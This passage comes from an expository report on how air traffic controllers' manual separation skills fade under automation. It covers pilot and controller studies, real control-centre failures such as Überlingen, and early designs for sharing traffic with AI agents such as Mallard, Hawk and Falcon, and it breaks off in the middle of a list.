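Airline pilots are a closer comparison for controllers than people who have stopped work altogether, because pilots stay on the job while automation does part of it. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) built on a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments and retested them after four months without flying. Those pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at thinking tasks, such as recalling procedures and keeping track of the aircraft's position.

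Casner's team tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator with various automated systems switched off. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying. Only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows the pilot where to steer, switched off. None practised navigating by radio beacons without the flight computer.

| Task without automation | Errors |
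|---|---|
| Stay on course during the arrival, flying by hand | 1 of 48 attempts |
| Hold the assigned height during the arrival, flying by hand | 5 of 48 attempts |
| Hold the assigned speed during the arrival, flying by hand | 7 of 48 attempts |
| Set the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 pilots |
| Identify the point at which to abandon the approach | 7 of 16 pilots |
| Fly the published heading after abandoning it | 6 of 16 pilots |

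The first three rows cover hand-flying without the autopilot or flight director, and the others cover navigation without the flight computer. Only one pilot completed the whole navigation task without an error. Nearly all the pilots could still operate the radio equipment, but they made mistakes when they failed to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next.

The researchers also made instruments fail and disabled the warnings that would normally identify the fault. When the altimeter failed, all 16 pilots remarked on it, but only 11 checked it against the other altimeters. All five pilots who didn't check strayed from their assigned altitude, as did seven of the 11 who checked.

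During the flights, an experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors, and differences in mind wandering accounted for about 30 percent of the variation in errors. Casner and colleagues suggested that pilots may keep their thinking skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing. That is plausible, but a pilot who is distracted during a flight may also navigate badly without having lost any skill.

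The larger weakness is that the researchers tested each pilot once and had no earlier scores for comparison. The experiment shows what these pilots could do after years with automation, but not how much skill they had lost or how quickly. Some of the navigation tasks may always have been harder than holding a course.

The hand-flying result is also disputed. *Flying the Needles* (2016), a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots flying an approach by hand, reports in its title that automation erodes fine-motor flying skills. Both findings can be true if pilots lose precision, because Casner's team counted only operationally significant errors, such as straying more than 300 feet from an assigned height, and would have missed smaller ones.

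Conflict detection is much more like the navigation and fault-finding tasks than like hand-flying, because a controller has to keep track of positions, compare sources of information and work out what will happen next. If controllers' skills fade in the same pattern as pilots', they would lose the more important part first. Controllers might protect this skill by following the software's decisions closely enough to keep making the same judgements themselves, but a display that dims most of the traffic would make this difficult.

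### When the traffic disappeared

In spring 2020, the pandemic reduced European air traffic by up to 95 percent. The drop could have served as a large natural experiment on controllers' skills, but no one seems to have tested how well they separated traffic before and after it. The available material is mostly surveys and official advice.

Controllers still separated aircraft by hand, but they had far fewer to separate. Austro Control (2021), Austria's air traffic control provider, noted that its approach controllers were no longer using skills such as managing stacks of aircraft that circle one above another while waiting to land. EASA's *Maintenance of ATCO skills* (2021) added that long periods working with combined sectors could make controllers forget the coordination procedures they need when all sectors are open.

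*The Effect to Human Performance and Wellbeing of Air Traffic Management* (Vink, 2021) surveyed 94 Austrian controllers in July 2020, 28 percent of those invited. Forty percent worried about losing skill, and about two thirds rated their mental workload low or very low. Vink concluded from this survey, a survey of engineers and reports of safety incidents that technical skills had not degraded, although confidence had. Vink attributed the retention of skills largely to the staff's professionalism and to support such as simulator training.

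This is weak evidence that skills last. The survey was done only about four months after traffic fell, and it asked controllers to judge themselves. EASA warns that people who are out of practice may judge themselves too generously. Incident reports are not much stronger evidence, because a rusty controller with few aircraft has few chances to make a mistake. Some of the reports Vink examined did mention being "rusty" after a long absence. Vink also worked for Austro Control, so this was not an outside assessment.

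As traffic began to return, the authorities worried mainly about how fast it would grow. EASA expected that if traffic grew gradually, daily practice would restore much of the skill, with extra training for less common situations. If it grew suddenly, controllers would not have time to readapt without special training or measures such as traffic limits. The agency advised control centres to include heavy-traffic simulator sessions in regular shifts and to share the available traffic among more controllers. Spain's ENAIRE planned online training, according to ATC Network's *ATC Special Bulletin 2020 Issue 1* (2020). Britain's NATS ran a refresher programme in 2021, according to its *Getting ready for regeneration* (2021).

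If separation software failed, a controller would go from no manual work to a full sector at once, the most sudden increase in workload possible. During the pandemic, controllers still did all of the separation, but in light traffic. With automated separation, they would watch heavy traffic and do little or none of the separation themselves, so the pandemic evidence can't show whether supervising a busy sector preserves the ability to run one. IFATCA (2025), the international federation of controllers' associations, has since raised the same concern about AI, naming manual conflict resolution and decisions under pressure as skills at risk.

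### Skill that nobody learned

A controller who has always worked with automated separation may never have learned to handle a busy sector by hand. Refresher training can't solve this, because it only restores skills that a controller once had. The gap might also go unnoticed for years, while older colleagues who have the skill are still on shift.

One possible solution is to use the software for training. Borst, Visser and colleagues (2016) tested this at Delft in *Ecological Approach to Train Air Traffic Control Novices in Conflict Detection*, using a display called the solution space diagram. For a chosen aircraft, it shows which combinations of speed and direction would lead to a loss of separation, so a trainee can see which turns are safe and why.

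Sixteen engineering students learned to recognise five types of conflict and the usual solution to each. Half trained with the diagram and half without it, for about three hours over two days. Everyone then took the final test on an ordinary radar display. In some test scenarios, a third aircraft blocked the usual solution.

Students who had trained with the diagram and those who had trained without it did not differ significantly overall. The researchers excluded one outlier from each group, which left seven students in each, so only a very large difference could have reached significance. In a right-angle crossing where the usual solution would not work, three of the seven students who had trained without the diagram chose the wrong aircraft to move, compared with one who had trained with it. Students who had trained with the diagram seemed to have more trouble recognising head-on conflicts.

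During training, students also used the diagram to steer aircraft just outside the danger zone and to choose the exact moment to send them back on course. When it was removed, they tended to turn aircraft back too early and then had to correct them. They also thought for longer before acting. Borst and colleagues saw this as a possible sign of deeper learning, but noted that controllers need to be decisive.

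The students had to resolve every conflict themselves, with or without the diagram. Trainees whose software resolved conflicts for them would get much less practice, so the experiment probably shows a favourable case. The training also lasted only three hours, while Borst and colleagues put the time needed to reach expert level at up to four years. The experiment therefore can't show the effects of a whole career with automation.

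### Rules on recent practice

Regulators try to prevent skill loss by limiting how long people can go without practice. According to Casner and colleagues, the rules for pilots reflect the early research on forgetting. A pilot can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone under visual rules, but only six months for flying under instrument rules, which relies more on the thinking skills that fade quickly.

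The requirements for controllers vary more. In Europe, a controller needs an endorsement for a particular unit. Keeping it requires refresher training and competence assessments, and can also require a minimum number of working hours a year. According to EASA, most EU countries used temporary exemptions during the pandemic. Jamaica's aviation authority told ATC Network that low traffic had not affected licences there, because the regulator had never set a minimum amount of traffic.

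No decay curve exists for controllers, so regulators can't have based these intervals on one. An interval based on long experience may still be sensible, but that experience is with controllers who separate traffic by hand whenever they work. If an hour of supervising software counts as an hour of practice, a controller could meet the requirement for years without resolving a single conflict. The rule would have to count manual separation instead, preferably in traffic as heavy as controllers would face in an outage.

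Training for unusual situations may not prepare people for a real failure that differs from the exercise. Seven of the 16 pilots in Casner's experiment said that they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their regular training, but they did no better than the other nine in any of the three instrument failures. With groups this small, the comparison could easily have missed a benefit. Casner and colleagues suspected that airlines rehearse a few familiar failures rather than the general skill of working out what is wrong. Control centres could have the same problem, because a controller who has rehearsed a complete outage with an alarm has not practised finding a conflict that the software missed.

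Regular spells of manual work are another option. In one experiment, 10-minute spells improved people's attention to automation, and the National Research Council panel thought they might also help people retain skill. But the experiment covered a single session, so it can't show whether 10 minutes a day would maintain a skill for years.

Control centres could also test each controller's manual skill and retrain those who fall below a set level, instead of retraining everyone at a fixed interval. Ten Hove and colleagues were working towards personalised training of this kind, and Griffiths and colleagues found that manual skill predicts how well people step in when automation fails. The test would have to score the controller's first attempt, before any warm-up, and researchers would still have to find out what score is good enough for a real outage. If controllers cannot reach that score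 with a practical amount of training, the panel's advice not to rely on skills that are likely to degrade would rule out manual separation as the fallback.

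## Real failures in control centres

In every case below, controllers had been separating the traffic themselves when a radar, radio, telephone, computer or alarm stopped working. They were therefore in practice, as supervisors of automated separation would not be. None of these cases was a failure of fully automated separation, so they can't show how well someone recovers after months of watching automation. But they include conditions that the simulations left out, such as several systems failing at once and colleagues not knowing about each other's problems.

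### What staff at European centres described

EUROCONTROL, the organisation that supports air traffic management across Europe, studied such failures in the early 2000s. For *Managing System Disturbances in ATM*, Shorrock and Straeter (2004) reviewed research and interviewed 31 staff, all but one at three centres. Nine were controllers, and 14 were engineers or technical managers.

Most technical failures never affected the controllers, because standby equipment took over. The controllers also said that no system failure had led to a loss of separation. That is reassuring, but a few people's recollections can't establish that such losses are rare.

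Some failures were much easier to notice than others. When one centre lost its combined radar data, the picture froze and a yellow cross appeared over it. A radio failure often gave no sign until the controller tried to talk to someone. If the labels of two aircraft swapped places, the controller might find out only when the wrong aircraft obeyed an instruction. Shorrock and Straeter expected more of these subtle failures in future, because hardware was becoming more reliable and centres were depending more on software.

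Preparation varied a good deal between centres. One centre told its newer controllers that a total loss of radar was impossible, so it didn't train them for one. Staff at another centre thought it unlikely but possible, and those at a third had experienced it often before they got a new system. Only two centres had written procedures for failures of their own equipment. At two centres, older controllers had learned to separate aircraft without radar, using position reports and flight strips, but newer ones had never learned this skill, even though the fallback requires it.

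### Working one failure through the framework

Shorrock and Straeter arranged their findings in a framework that follows a failure from cause to outcome. It distinguishes the technical failure, such as a crashed computer, from the functional disturbance, which is what the controller can no longer do or trust. It also separates the controllers' recovery from the engineers', and one group can succeed while the other is still struggling. Controllers detect the disturbance, interpret what it means for the traffic and limit its effects, while engineers detect, diagnose and correct the fault.

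The framework is the basis of the Recovery from Automation Failure Tool (RAFT), a computer program that EUROCONTROL issued separately. A group of staff use it to work through a possible failure before it happens. The table illustrates the steps of the framework and is not output from the program. It covers the loss of the central computer that supplies flight plans, drawing on the interviews and on a real failure at West Drayton, near London, in June 2000.

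| Step | Loss of the flight-plan computer |
|---|---|
| Context | Traffic is heavy. There are just enough staff for the open positions, and few have practised this failure. |
| Cause | New settings, installed two days earlier to improve the printing of flight strips, trigger an old software error. |
| Problem | The computer stops (technical failure). New flight plans don't arrive, and automatic coordination with neighbouring sectors stops (functional disturbance). |
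| Effects and exposure | Every workstation loses the data. If the data return within three minutes, controllers hardly notice. If not, every arriving flight adds work. |
| Recovery by controllers | A brown border on the display reveals the problem. Supervisors stop new traffic and recall staff. After six minutes, the centre declares manual operations, and controllers write strips by hand and coordinate by telephone. |
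| Recovery by engineers | They find the fault, restore the software and reload the flight data. |
| Outcome | Both groups watch for a repeat. If the repair fails or causes another problem, they go back to an earlier step. |

An exercise like this is better at finding gaps in a plan than at predicting how well people will perform. At one centre, a fire cut sixty communication lines for six to eight hours. Controllers had no telephone numbers for the airports because they had always used speed-dial buttons. A group working through the loss of the telephones could have spotted that beforehand. But the framework doesn't predict whether a controller will need 30 seconds or 90 to notice a conflict. Shorrock and Straeter recommended testing RAFT's predictions against recoveries in simulators or at work.

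### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 airliner collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. The Zurich centre was controlling both aircraft. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident investigation bureau (BFU), says the controller noticed the conflict without help, but about a minute too late to keep the aircraft properly separated.

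Engineers were reorganising Zurich's sectors that night and had switched the controllers' workstations to a fallback mode. This removed the visual conflict alert and the automatic matching of new radar targets with flight plans. The engineers also switched off the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres, and the backup telephone system had a fault. The radar picture, the radio and an audible conflict alert still worked. In fallback mode, controllers had to keep aircraft 7 miles apart horizontally instead of 5.

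Two controllers were on duty, but one was resting in a lounge, a night-time practice that managers had tolerated for years. The other was responsible for all of Zurich's airspace and also had to guide a delayed Airbus towards Friedrichshafen. This controller had to move between two workstations with different radio frequencies, and spent time trying to reach Friedrichshafen by telephone.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
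|---|---|
| 342 | The Boeing levels off at 36,000 feet. |
| 321 | The Tupolev's crew calls Zurich, at the same height and about 64 miles from the Boeing. The controller does not notice the conflict. |
| About 150 | The visual alert would have appeared at Zurich. |
| 128 | A conflict alert appears at the neighbouring Karlsruhe centre. |
| 116 | Controllers at Karlsruhe start trying to telephone Zurich. They make eleven attempts and never get through. |
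| 103 | Last moment at which a normal descent would preserve separation. |
| 50 | Collision-avoidance systems in both cockpits warn of nearby traffic. |
| 43 | The Zurich controller starts telling the Tupolev's crew to descend. |
| 36 | The instruction ends as the aircraft lose the required 7 miles. The cockpit systems tell the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. |
| 32 | The audible alert sounds at Zurich, but nobody hears it. |
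| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledges it. |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent. The controller is dealing with the Airbus and does not hear. |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. |

The visual alert would have left the controller about 47 seconds to notice the pair and start the instruction. The head-on example allowed 20 seconds to decide what to do about a highlighted pair, so 47 seconds would probably have been enough. The BFU also concluded that the alert would have drawn the controller's attention in time to avoid the loss of separation.

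The controller knew that the workstation was in fallback mode and remembered the 7-mile rule, but only later remembered that the visual alert was missing. A memorandum had mentioned the fallback mode but did not list the functions it removed, and neither controller had read the written instructions. A disabled alert looks the same as a working one when there are no conflicts, so this one gave the controller no more warning than software that misses a conflict, even though the engineers had switched it off deliberately.

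The alert was only a backup, though. The BFU pointed out that air traffic control must work without it and judged the fallback radar good enough for safe operation. The BFU gave more weight to the staffing. Management had assigned two people, one of them a system manager, to help during the work. Both were present, but nobody had told the controller why they were there.

Traffic density can't explain the late detection, since three aircraft needed attention and the BFU thought that one controller could have handled them safely. But the Airbus and the telephones took up the time that the controller needed to check the other two. Competing tasks had the same effect in several experiments. Here, however, the competing task came partly from the equipment failure itself, whereas experimenters normally keep the other equipment working. A controller in the EUROCONTROL interviews said that it is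 easy to neglect routine traffic when a conflict and a technical failure coincide.

#### Two correct instructions that conflicted

According to the BFU, the controller's late instruction would still have prevented the collision if the cockpit systems had not also given instructions. Both crews descended, the Boeing's following its cockpit system and the Tupolev's following the controller. This fatal mismatch between controller and cockpit system was the same kind as in NASA's 2008 simulation.

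The two cockpit systems had coordinated their advice, but the controller's display did not show it. The radar picture updated every 12 seconds, so the Boeing's descent became visible only 8 seconds before the collision. By then the controller had seen the Tupolev begin to descend, assumed that the conflict was over and gone back to handling the Airbus.

The BFU held that pilots must always follow the cockpit system's instruction to climb or descend, even if a controller has told them otherwise. The international rules in 2002 didn't make this clear. The Tupolev's flight manual prohibited manoeuvres against the system's advice but also described air traffic control as the main protection against collision. Everyone who might act therefore has to know beforehand which instruction takes priority, because there is no time to work it out during the conflict.

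### When radar, radio or power disappears

At Überlingen, the controller could still see and talk to both aircraft. In April 2025, a telecommunications fault cut off both radar and radio for up to about 90 seconds for the controllers in Philadelphia who guide traffic to and from Newark airport, near New York. They knew at once that something was wrong, but they couldn't see the aircraft or tell the crews what to do. The pilots still had their own navigation and collision-avoidance equipment.

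An aircraft flying at 250 knots covers a little over 6 miles in 90 seconds, about twice the 3-mile separation that controllers commonly use near airports. During such an outage, a controller's skill at resolving conflicts does not help. Safety depends on whether the instructions crews already have keep the aircraft apart long enough.

The Federal Aviation Administration slowed traffic into Newark and later capped flights there. Some controllers took leave because of the stress, so capacity stayed reduced long after the signal returned. Simulations that end a few minutes after the failure can't capture this lasting effect. One controller in the EUROCONTROL study also called stress management essential after such events.

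The length of an outage is a poor guide to its severity. One of the European centres lost all its radar for 100 seconds, slightly longer than the Newark outage, but this happened early in the morning, and the centre didn't limit traffic or receive any incident reports.

A very short fault can also cause a long disruption. Shorrock and Straeter describe how a routine test of the power supply at the Seattle en-route centre in January 1999 interrupted the power for less than a second. The computers had to restart, and the main radar displays, the backup radar displays and the computer-based radio and telephone system all failed. Communications took more than half an hour to reload, and the radar displays took 45 to 75 minutes to return. Controllers restored a limited service within a few minutes, using paper strips and an emergency radio that had its own wiring.

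The radio worked because it didn't depend on the computers. The backup display was much less useful because the same interruption disabled both displays. In Sydney in July 2000, the main and backup power both failed during the evening peak. Power returned after about two minutes, but the computers took another ten to restart. Meanwhile, pilots talked to one another by radio and aircraft flew holding patterns fixed in advance.

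Planned engineering work played a part at Überlingen, Seattle and West Drayton. At Christchurch, New Zealand, software maintenance led to the temporary loss of all the usual radio channels in one sector. These are selected cases, so we can't use them to estimate what share of failures start this way. But they suggest that planners should not treat a failure during maintenance as a rare coincidence. Maintenance can cause a fault and also take away the equipment and colleagues that would help controllers recover.

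Few researchers have simulated the loss of the radar picture itself. In a 2001 study that Shorrock and Straeter summarise, Low and Donohoe tracked London controllers' eye movements during simulated radar failures. At first, controllers kept scanning the blank screen in much the same pattern as before. As the failure went on, they became less aware of the traffic, mainly because they lost track of where the aircraft were. When the display lost only call signs and heights, the controllers searched more slowly and concentrated on the areas around Heathrow and Gatwick, paying little or no attention to the rest.

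These controllers had been working the traffic right up to the failure, so their mental picture of it was as current as possible, but it still went out of date before the exercise ended. A controller who had only been supervising would start with a poorer picture.

### Stopping new arrivals

Control centres usually respond to a major failure by stopping more aircraft from entering their airspace. One European centre sets a zero flow rate, meaning neighbouring centres send it no more traffic. It then raises the rate in steps as controllers regain control, and lets departures from local airports resume gradually. If all the radar fails, controllers also pass the aircraft they already have to neighbouring centres as quickly as they can.

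Stopping arrivals works well in the long run but does nothing about the aircraft already in the sector. Suppose $N$ aircraft are spread evenly through a sector that each takes $T$ minutes to cross. With no new arrivals, the number left after $t$ minutes is

$$N\left(1 - \frac{t}{T}\right)$$

so the time until only $K$ remain is

$$t = T\left(1 - \frac{K}{N}\right).$$

The table uses a crossing time of 15 minutes and the four traffic limits from NASA's 2012 simulation.

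| Aircraft at the failure | Possible pairs | Minutes until 18 remain | Minutes until 12 remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 153 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 22 | 231 | 2.7 | 6.8 |
| 27 | 351 | 5.0 | 8.3 |
| 36 | 630 | 7.5 | 10.0 |

If a controller can manage 18 aircraft by hand, they can take over a sector of 18 immediately. A sector of 36 would take seven and a half minutes to fall to that number, even if arrivals stopped at once, and a head-on conflict can need action within two minutes. If the failure has also taken away the tools that controllers had in NASA's baseline condition, 12 may be a more realistic limit, and reaching it would take ten minutes.

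Arrivals don't stop immediately, either. An airliner cruising at 480 knots covers 8 miles a minute. If it is 16 miles from the boundary when the failure happens, the neighbouring controller has two minutes to hear about the problem and turn the aircraft or put it in a holding pattern. Stopping arrivals also requires working telephones, which Zurich did not have. Until the flow stops, new aircraft replace those that leave, so every minute of delay adds a minute to the times in the table.

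Controllers often also use wider spacing, because a fallback radar picture may be less accurate. This makes the remaining aircraft safer once they are in position, but it first creates more work. In randomly crossing traffic at one height, the number of pairs of aircraft that will pass within a given distance is proportional to that distance. Raising the minimum from 5 miles to 7 therefore increases the number of conflicts by 40 percent, when the controller has the least help. The extra conflicts are milder, but the controller still has to find and judge them.

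Some interviewees said that in an emergency they might have to reduce vertical separation to 500 feet, half the usual distance, to get more usable levels. When radar has failed or may be wrong, height may be the quickest way to separate aircraft, and 500 feet is safer than no separation.

The system for limiting traffic can fail too. Europe has a central computer that assigns departure times so that too many flights don't reach the same airspace at once. *Here's what happens when Europe's slot system crashes* (Mumford, 2018) describes its breakdown on 3 April 2018. The contingency plan gave airports a table of fixed intervals between departures, depending on the destination. Fixed intervals need little computing, but they can't adjust to where the traffic is. The failure affected traffic planning rather than a control centre, so controllers could still see and separate the aircraft in the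 air.

Switching the automation back on may require another cut in traffic. Shorrock and Straeter explain that after a flight-data failure, controllers have to move from handwritten strips to electronic ones while still handling aircraft. One centre might have to return to a zero flow rate to make room for this extra work. Full recovery sometimes had to wait until late at night, when there were few aircraft.

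## Sharing traffic with AI and limiting what must be recovered

The controllers in those failures at least had recent practice at separating aircraft by hand. Some designers of automated separation are trying to preserve part of that advantage. One approach keeps the controller working on some of the flights, and another has the software put aircraft on paths that stay safe even if nobody sends another instruction. All the trials so far have kept the software running, so they show how the designs work in normal operation but not how well people recover when the software fails.

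### Giving the software the simple flights

EUROCONTROL's Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre handles traffic above 24,500 feet over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and north-western Germany. Its ARGOS project would let a computer handle "basic" flights by itself, such as high overflights that need little attention. Controllers would keep the flights that change height or interact with several others.

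de Rooij, Tisza and Borst (2024), in *Flight-Based Control Allocation*, set out the reasoning. Automation usually takes over one part of the work on every flight, which leaves the controller checking the machine's decisions, and checking a solution can take longer than finding one. A controller who has full charge of some flights still plans, detects conflicts and resolves them all day. That should keep both skill and attention from fading.

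Controllers would practise on the harder flights, which is an advantage, but on only part of the traffic. Maastricht hopes to use the saved effort to run larger or busier sectors with the same staff. A controller could therefore stay well practised at handling 15 flights but have to handle 30 after an outage.

### Six controllers and a digital colleague

Six Maastricht controllers, with an average of about 15 years' experience, each worked one 90-minute run. The sector held 15 to 30 flights at a time, while a controller normally has 20 to 25. The controllers could delegate any flight to the software and take it back at any time. The software kept delegated flights apart by changing their altitude, but it couldn't turn aircraft or send them on shortcuts. The controller had to resolve any conflict between a delegated flight and one under manual control.

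The controllers left flights with the software for 77 percent of the total flying time but gave 51 percent of the instructions. They often took over a flight, sent it on a shortcut towards its exit point and handed it back.

Sharing traffic like this seems good for keeping controllers in practice, but they gave only 30 percent of the height changes. Many of their other instructions were shortcuts, and they said they would have delegated more flights if the software could have given shortcuts too. So some of the work that kept them involved existed only because the software was limited, and a better version would remove that work.

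Workload did not clearly fall as controllers delegated more. One controller, whose airspace was almost entirely automated, started redirecting flights by hand after about an hour to "test" the software. De Rooij and colleagues thought this might have been a sign of boredom.

All six controllers said they paid less attention to the delegated flights, although they knew they were still responsible for them. Habit may have contributed, because the display showed these flights in blue, which on Maastricht's own screens marks flights that another controller is handling. Once, a delegated flight and a manual one came close enough to set off the short-term conflict alert. The alert surprised the controller, who said that the aircraft had emerged from "a sea of blue aircraft". A later paper, *Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, Tisza and colleagues,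 2022), suggested that controllers had erased delegated flights from their mental picture.

That goes somewhat beyond the evidence, which is one incident and what controllers said about themselves. Nobody tested what they knew about the blue flights. But it fits the loss of awareness that other experiments found when software took over detection, and it would matter a great deal in an outage. With an average of 21 flights in the sector, about 16 would have been blue, and the controller would get them all back at once after largely ignoring them.

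### Conflicts between a manual flight and a delegated one

Delegation also creates mixed conflicts, in which the controller directs one aircraft, the software directs the other, and neither has the other's plan. *Flight Allocation in Shared Human-Automation En-Route Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, Borst and colleagues, 2021), the first report on the six-controller experiment, describes controllers taking flights back solely to prevent unexpected descents, because the display didn't show where the software would start them.

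The 2022 paper describes several ways to resolve a conflict between an aircraft handled by software and one handled by the controller. The controller can resolve it or delegate the second aircraft to the software as well. The software can propose a solution for the controller to accept or reject. It can also steer its own aircraft around the other, which takes the least human effort but rules out solutions that move the controller's aircraft. If the software and the controller both act, they may keep reacting to each other. For much the same reason, controllers and TSAFE sometimes sent turns that cancelled each other out in NASA's 2008 simulation.

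It would be better to have fewer mixed conflicts to begin with. If a sector holds $N$ flights and the controller keeps $M$ of them, the number of mixed pairs is

$$M(N - M).$$

If the controller and the software split 20 flights evenly, 100 of the 190 possible pairs are mixed, with one flight handled by each. If the controller keeps only five flights, 75 pairs are mixed. An even split therefore produces the most mixed pairs, although fewer of them are likely to conflict if the software chooses flights that are unlikely to meet the controller's.

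de Rooij (2025), in *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control*, tested two ways of choosing them with 14 Maastricht controllers. Each controller worked the same 25 minutes of Brussels traffic twice, with about half the flights automated. One rule gave the software overflights and the streams to and from Amsterdam. The other predicted every flight's path in advance and, where two flights were likely to come near each other, gave both to the controller or both to the software. Controllers preferred the second rule, which also made flights slightly more efficient. The software could now give shortcuts, and it flagged mixed conflicts up to eight minutes before a loss of separation.

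In another experiment in the dissertation, controllers looked at real traffic and marked the aircraft that made one flight harder to handle. A computer model then picked out 89 percent of the aircraft that every controller in a group had marked, mainly from how closely each would pass the flight and whether their heights overlapped. It was much worse at predicting the controllers' ratings of how complex the flight was, accounting for about 16 percent of the variation. So software can identify fairly well which flights belong together, but a flight it classes as simple may not seem simple to the controller. Another Delft thesis, *Developing a complexity-based flight allocator*, also sorts flights mainly by how many others they are likely to interact with.

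In the 14-controller experiment, controllers could not take back a delegated flight. This kept the comparison between the two rules clean, but it also ruled out the action that recovery would require. The traffic level suggests that recovery would have been hard. Up to 35 flights were in the airspace at once, while a Maastricht controller running all those sectors together is normally allowed at most 24. If the software had stopped at the peak and neighbouring sectors had sent no more aircraft, the number would have taken nearly five minutes to fall to 24, assuming each flight took 15 minutes to cross the airspace.

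### Mallard and the lost radio

Project Bluebird, a partnership of NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, is developing AI agents that control simulated British traffic. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, Mallard, which is designed to choose plans that keep aircraft separated even if radio contact fails. This would help with the shortage of time for recovery.

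Mallard is for airspace where aircraft follow fixed satellite-guided routes. Each route has a parallel lane 3.5 miles away on each side, so the two outer lanes are 7 miles apart. The navigation standard requires aircraft to stay within a mile of their lane, which leaves at least 5 miles between aircraft in opposite outer lanes.

Suppose an eastbound and a westbound airliner are on the same route at the same height, 100 miles apart and each flying at 480 knots.

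1. Mallard gives each aircraft the most efficient plan, as if there were no other traffic. Both plans follow the centre of the route.
2. It simulates the sector up to an hour ahead, with variations in wind and in how quickly pilots respond. The two aircraft lose separation after about six minutes.
3. It looks up head-on conflicts in a ranked list of solutions that draws on controllers' expertise. The preferred one moves each aircraft into the lane on its own left, so the eastbound flight goes north and the westbound one south.
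4. It simulates the whole sector again with this change. If the eastbound flight now conflicts with a third aircraft, Mallard changes the plan further or tries the next solution, such as a descent.
5. It also simulates 15 minutes in which no aircraft receives another instruction. The two airliners stay in their lanes and pass about 7 miles apart.
6. It sends the two instructions. The return to the centre of the route is a separate instruction, which Mallard sends only when the aircraft have passed each other.

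A controller might instead turn one aircraft 30 degrees off the route. That works if the controller can turn it back later. If contact fails before then, the aircraft may continue out of the sector or into other traffic.

Taken literally, the 15-minute check is very demanding. Two airliners closing at 16 miles a minute are 245 miles apart 15 minutes before they lose separation. Many sectors are smaller than that, so Mallard would have to separate a head-on pair as soon as it controlled both aircraft. Also, if contact failed between the two instructions, just one aircraft would have changed lanes, and the two would pass only 3.5 miles apart.

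Kent and colleagues wrote the check for lost radio contact, but an aircraft that receives no instructions flies the same way whether the radio or Mallard has failed. If the check worked as intended, controllers would have up to 15 minutes after an outage before aircraft already in the sector needed instructions, compared with about two minutes in the head-on example. Fifteen minutes is also longer than the ten minutes a sector would take to go from 36 aircraft to 12 once arrivals stopped.

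The check depends on the accuracy of the simulation. If Mallard has the wrong height or speed for an aircraft, the error affects both the plan and its test, and the result is an ordinary missed conflict with no extra time to recover.

Mallard tries combinations of only up to three successive changes. If none makes the whole sector safe, it sends the two aircraft to empty flight levels and alerts a controller. The controller would then have to take over just when the traffic is too complex for the software to resolve, which is the situation Bainbridge warned about. In severe weather, when aircraft can't keep to their lanes, controllers would take over completely. They would therefore still need to be able to run a sector by hand on some of the hardest days.

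Mallard is at an early stage. British controllers and instructors have reviewed its logic and found it broadly similar to their own, and it has resolved conflicts in a few simple scenarios. Later studies still need to determine how a controller should step in and overrule it.

### AI agents take a trainee's exam

Two other Bluebird agents, Hawk and Falcon, have gone through a more formal test. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which was adapted from the five-month basic course that NATS gives new trainees. Hawk follows rules its developers drew up from interviews with experts. Falcon searches for the best set of flight paths by repeatedly adjusting them.

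Each agent ran three half-hour exam exercises in a fictional sector. The exercises were reserved for the exam, as they are for human trainees. An instructor watched each run, graded it on a four-point scale and wrote a report. A certified assessor then read all the reports before deciding whether each skill was satisfactory.

| Agent and date of test | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
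|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Below standard | Below standard | Below standard | Met standard |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Below standard | Below standard | Below standard | Below standard |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Below standard | Met standard | Met standard | Met standard |

"Controlling" covers how well the agent directs aircraft, and "coordination" covers whether the aircraft leave the sector at the agreed height. Carvell and colleagues left out radio communication and human factors, which trainees also have to pass.

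At least seven instructors graded each of 19 runs, some by agents and some by human trainees. Their agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings, and it was about the same for agents as for trainees. One instructor's grade is therefore informative but not precise, which is a good reason to have an assessor weigh several reports.

The failures on safety occurred even though the assessors' comments record no loss of separation for either agent. This is because trainees have to ensure separation, which means giving instructions that would keep the aircraft apart even if no further instruction followed. For example, if one flight has to climb through another's level, a careful controller first clears it to 1,000 feet below that level and lets it continue when the two have passed. A less careful controller clears it all the way up and plans to turn it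 later if necessary, which may also work but depends on someone being there to give the turn.

The assessor counted one unsafe instruction and six occasions on which Hawk failed to ensure separation, or about one such failure every 15 minutes. If Hawk had stopped at one of those moments, a controller could have had to take over two aircraft that needed an instruction soon. The traditional rule taught to trainees and Mallard's lost-radio check both protect against this, and by that standard neither Hawk nor Falcon was ready.

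The human acted as an examiner, and the paper describes no run in which either agent failed and a person took over. The results show how close the agents are to a trainee's standard, but not how well an instructor who had been watching Hawk for half an hour could continue its work.

### Consulting the controller early

*Autonomy Degradation Workspace* (Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg) proposes another way to avoid a rushed handover. In this design, software handles the details of separation while the controller sets goals and makes longer-term plans. When the software reaches the limit of what it may decide alone, it sends the controller a question while there is still time to think.

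In their example, two aircraft are on crossing paths and will pass too close. The most efficient solution is to turn one of them slightly right, but that would take it 1.7 miles closer to the neighbouring sector than the rules allow. A left turn is permitted but longer. The process has four steps:

1. The software identifies the need for a decision, because only the controller can ask the neighbouring sector for an exception.
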